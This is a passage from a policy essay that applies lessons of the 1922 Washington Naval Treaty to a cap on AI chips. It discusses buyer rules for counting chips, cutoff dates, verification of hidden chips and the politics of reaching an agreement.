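The buyer rule also has gaps. Nvidia holds billions of dollars' worth of unsold stock, and an agreement could count the finished chips in it against the designer's home country until they are sold. Rented chips are harder to assign. If a company from country A owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a company from B, the buyer rule counts the chips against A although B gets the computing power. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to follow the customer for this reason, but customers can change from month to month. A cap could count chips against the owner's country and separately limit how much computing power each party may rent from the other side's companies.

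Negotiators might also copy the treaty's ban on seizing foreign ships under construction. A government that left the agreement would be tempted to take the chips its factories were making for others. A written ban would not physically stop it, so other members would have to spread packaging and storage across several countries to protect their orders.

### Announcement, signature or entry into force

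The date on which chips are counted matters far more than it did for battleships. The powers signed the naval treaty 86 days after the conference opened, and it took effect 643 days after the opening. If a chip agreement followed the same timetable and the installed stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the stock would grow by factors of

$2.6^{86/365} \approx 1.25$ and $2.6^{643/365} \approx 5.4$.

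A cap based on the number of chips held when the agreement takes effect would therefore allow more than five times as many chips as existed when talks began, even if nobody rushed to acquire more beforehand.

Choosing a later date has much the same effect as counting chips at an earlier stage. In the invented example, if owners install everything now in transit or fabrication over the next nine months, a count of installed chips at that point gives at least 13.5 to 6, the same result as including fabrication today. B would benefit from a delay of that length, but A would benefit from a longer one because its 4 million chips on order would arrive. The parties may therefore dispute the date because it changes the ratio.

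Setting the cutoff at the day of the announcement, or better the day before, leaves the least room to rush production. Hughes did this for smaller warships. It requires records of what existed on a day when no inspector was present. For chips those records are fairly good, because TSMC logs each batch and shippers date their documents. Both governments could keep producing chips during the talks in case no agreement was reached, but they would know that chips started after the cutoff might end up in storage.

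The objection is that one government rarely controls when a cap is announced. Hughes surprised the other delegations, but a chip cap would probably follow months of preparatory talks and press leaks, so companies could start buying long before the announcement. A cutoff date some months before the announcement would catch some of these purchases, but the government whose chip stock had grown faster in those months would object.

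Recent shipping rules offer another safeguard. IMO (2026) prints a three-part test for a new pollution zone in the Norwegian Sea. The stricter engine standard applies to a ship if any one of these is true:

- Its building contract dates from 1 March 2026 or later.
- It has no building contract, and its keel dates from 1 September 2026 or later.
- The yard delivers it on or after 1 March 2030.

*New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean*, by the ship certifier DNV, says this prevents owners from escaping the standard by laying keels early. DNV's *North-east Atlantic joins the expanding network of ECAs* reports that a later zone uses the same test with dates in 2027 and 2031. The delivery date is probably the most effective part of the test. Owners could still have signed contracts early, since the IMO adopted the Norwegian rule in October 2024, but an early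 contract does not exempt a ship that is not ready by 2030.

A chip agreement could combine a past starting date with a deadline for finishing. For example, it might count a chip towards a party's ceiling only if the factory had started its wafer before the announcement and the owner had installed it within ten months. A stockpile of half-processed wafers would then lose its exemption. Governments could promise at signature not to sell or hide chips. Deadlines for registering or destroying chips could run from the agreement's entry into force, when inspectors would first have a legal right to enter.

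### How far the naval comparison goes

19FortyFive, a defence website, observes that the Washington treaty benefited from battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". The delegates could list the ships by name, and anybody could see a battleship on a building slip. A treaty couldn't name 14 million chips. The nearest substitute is a register of serial numbers. Inspectors would check it by visiting some sites and comparing factory output with what owners declare, though such a check can miss a good deal.

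How much hidden chips matter depends on the purpose of the cap. One hidden battleship would have added more than 5 per cent to the American fleet of 18, while 100,000 hidden chips would add only 1 per cent to A's installed stock. If the two parties mainly want to keep a stable ratio, they could tolerate an extra 1 per cent. If they want to prevent any large training run, 100,000 hidden chips would be far too many.

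Chips of the same model are interchangeable, so they are easier to swap or replace than warships. Japan had to redesign its second carrier when an earthquake wrecked Amagi, whereas the owner of a damaged rack can install another of the same model. But identical chips are also easier to move between sites before an inspection, and an inspector who finds one in the wrong place may not know where it came from.

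Every naval rule that relied on delay would be weaker for accelerators, because a country could replace destroyed ones in about nine months, while a navy needed years to replace a scrapped battleship. The eighteen months that the treaty allowed to finish scrapping a ship would therefore be far too long for chips.

For the same reason, one lesson that Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy draws from the conference applies even more strongly to chips. He argues that the ability to build weapons mattered as much as the fleets themselves. Japanese naval officials told Katō to accept less than 70 per cent of American strength if he had to, because Japan could not win a building race. In a chip negotiation, the party with access to more factories would have a similar advantage. But American chip companies depend heavily on Taiwan, whereas American shipyards were in the United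 States.

Costlow also finds that limits on battleships pushed competition into other ships. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than the American ones and intended them as substitutes for battleships. A chip cap could likewise push competition into processors just outside its definition, such as powerful graphics cards, and into research that gets more out of each chip. Counting by computing power would bring some of those processors under the cap but would not limit the research.

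The political conditions may be the weakest part of the comparison. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, attribute the treaty to domestic pressure to cut spending and to British and Japanese fear of what American yards could build. They were writing about nuclear weapons, and they doubted that China's leaders felt either pressure. Costlow makes the stronger claim that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made.

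If he is right, AI chips are a harder case than battleships. Cancelling a hull in 1921 saved public money, but in 2026 private companies are paying for most of the chips because they expect to profit from them. A government that cancelled their orders would save little public money and might owe a great deal in compensation. It would need another reason to stop, such as fear of what the chips could train, and both governments would have to feel that fear strongly enough at the same time.
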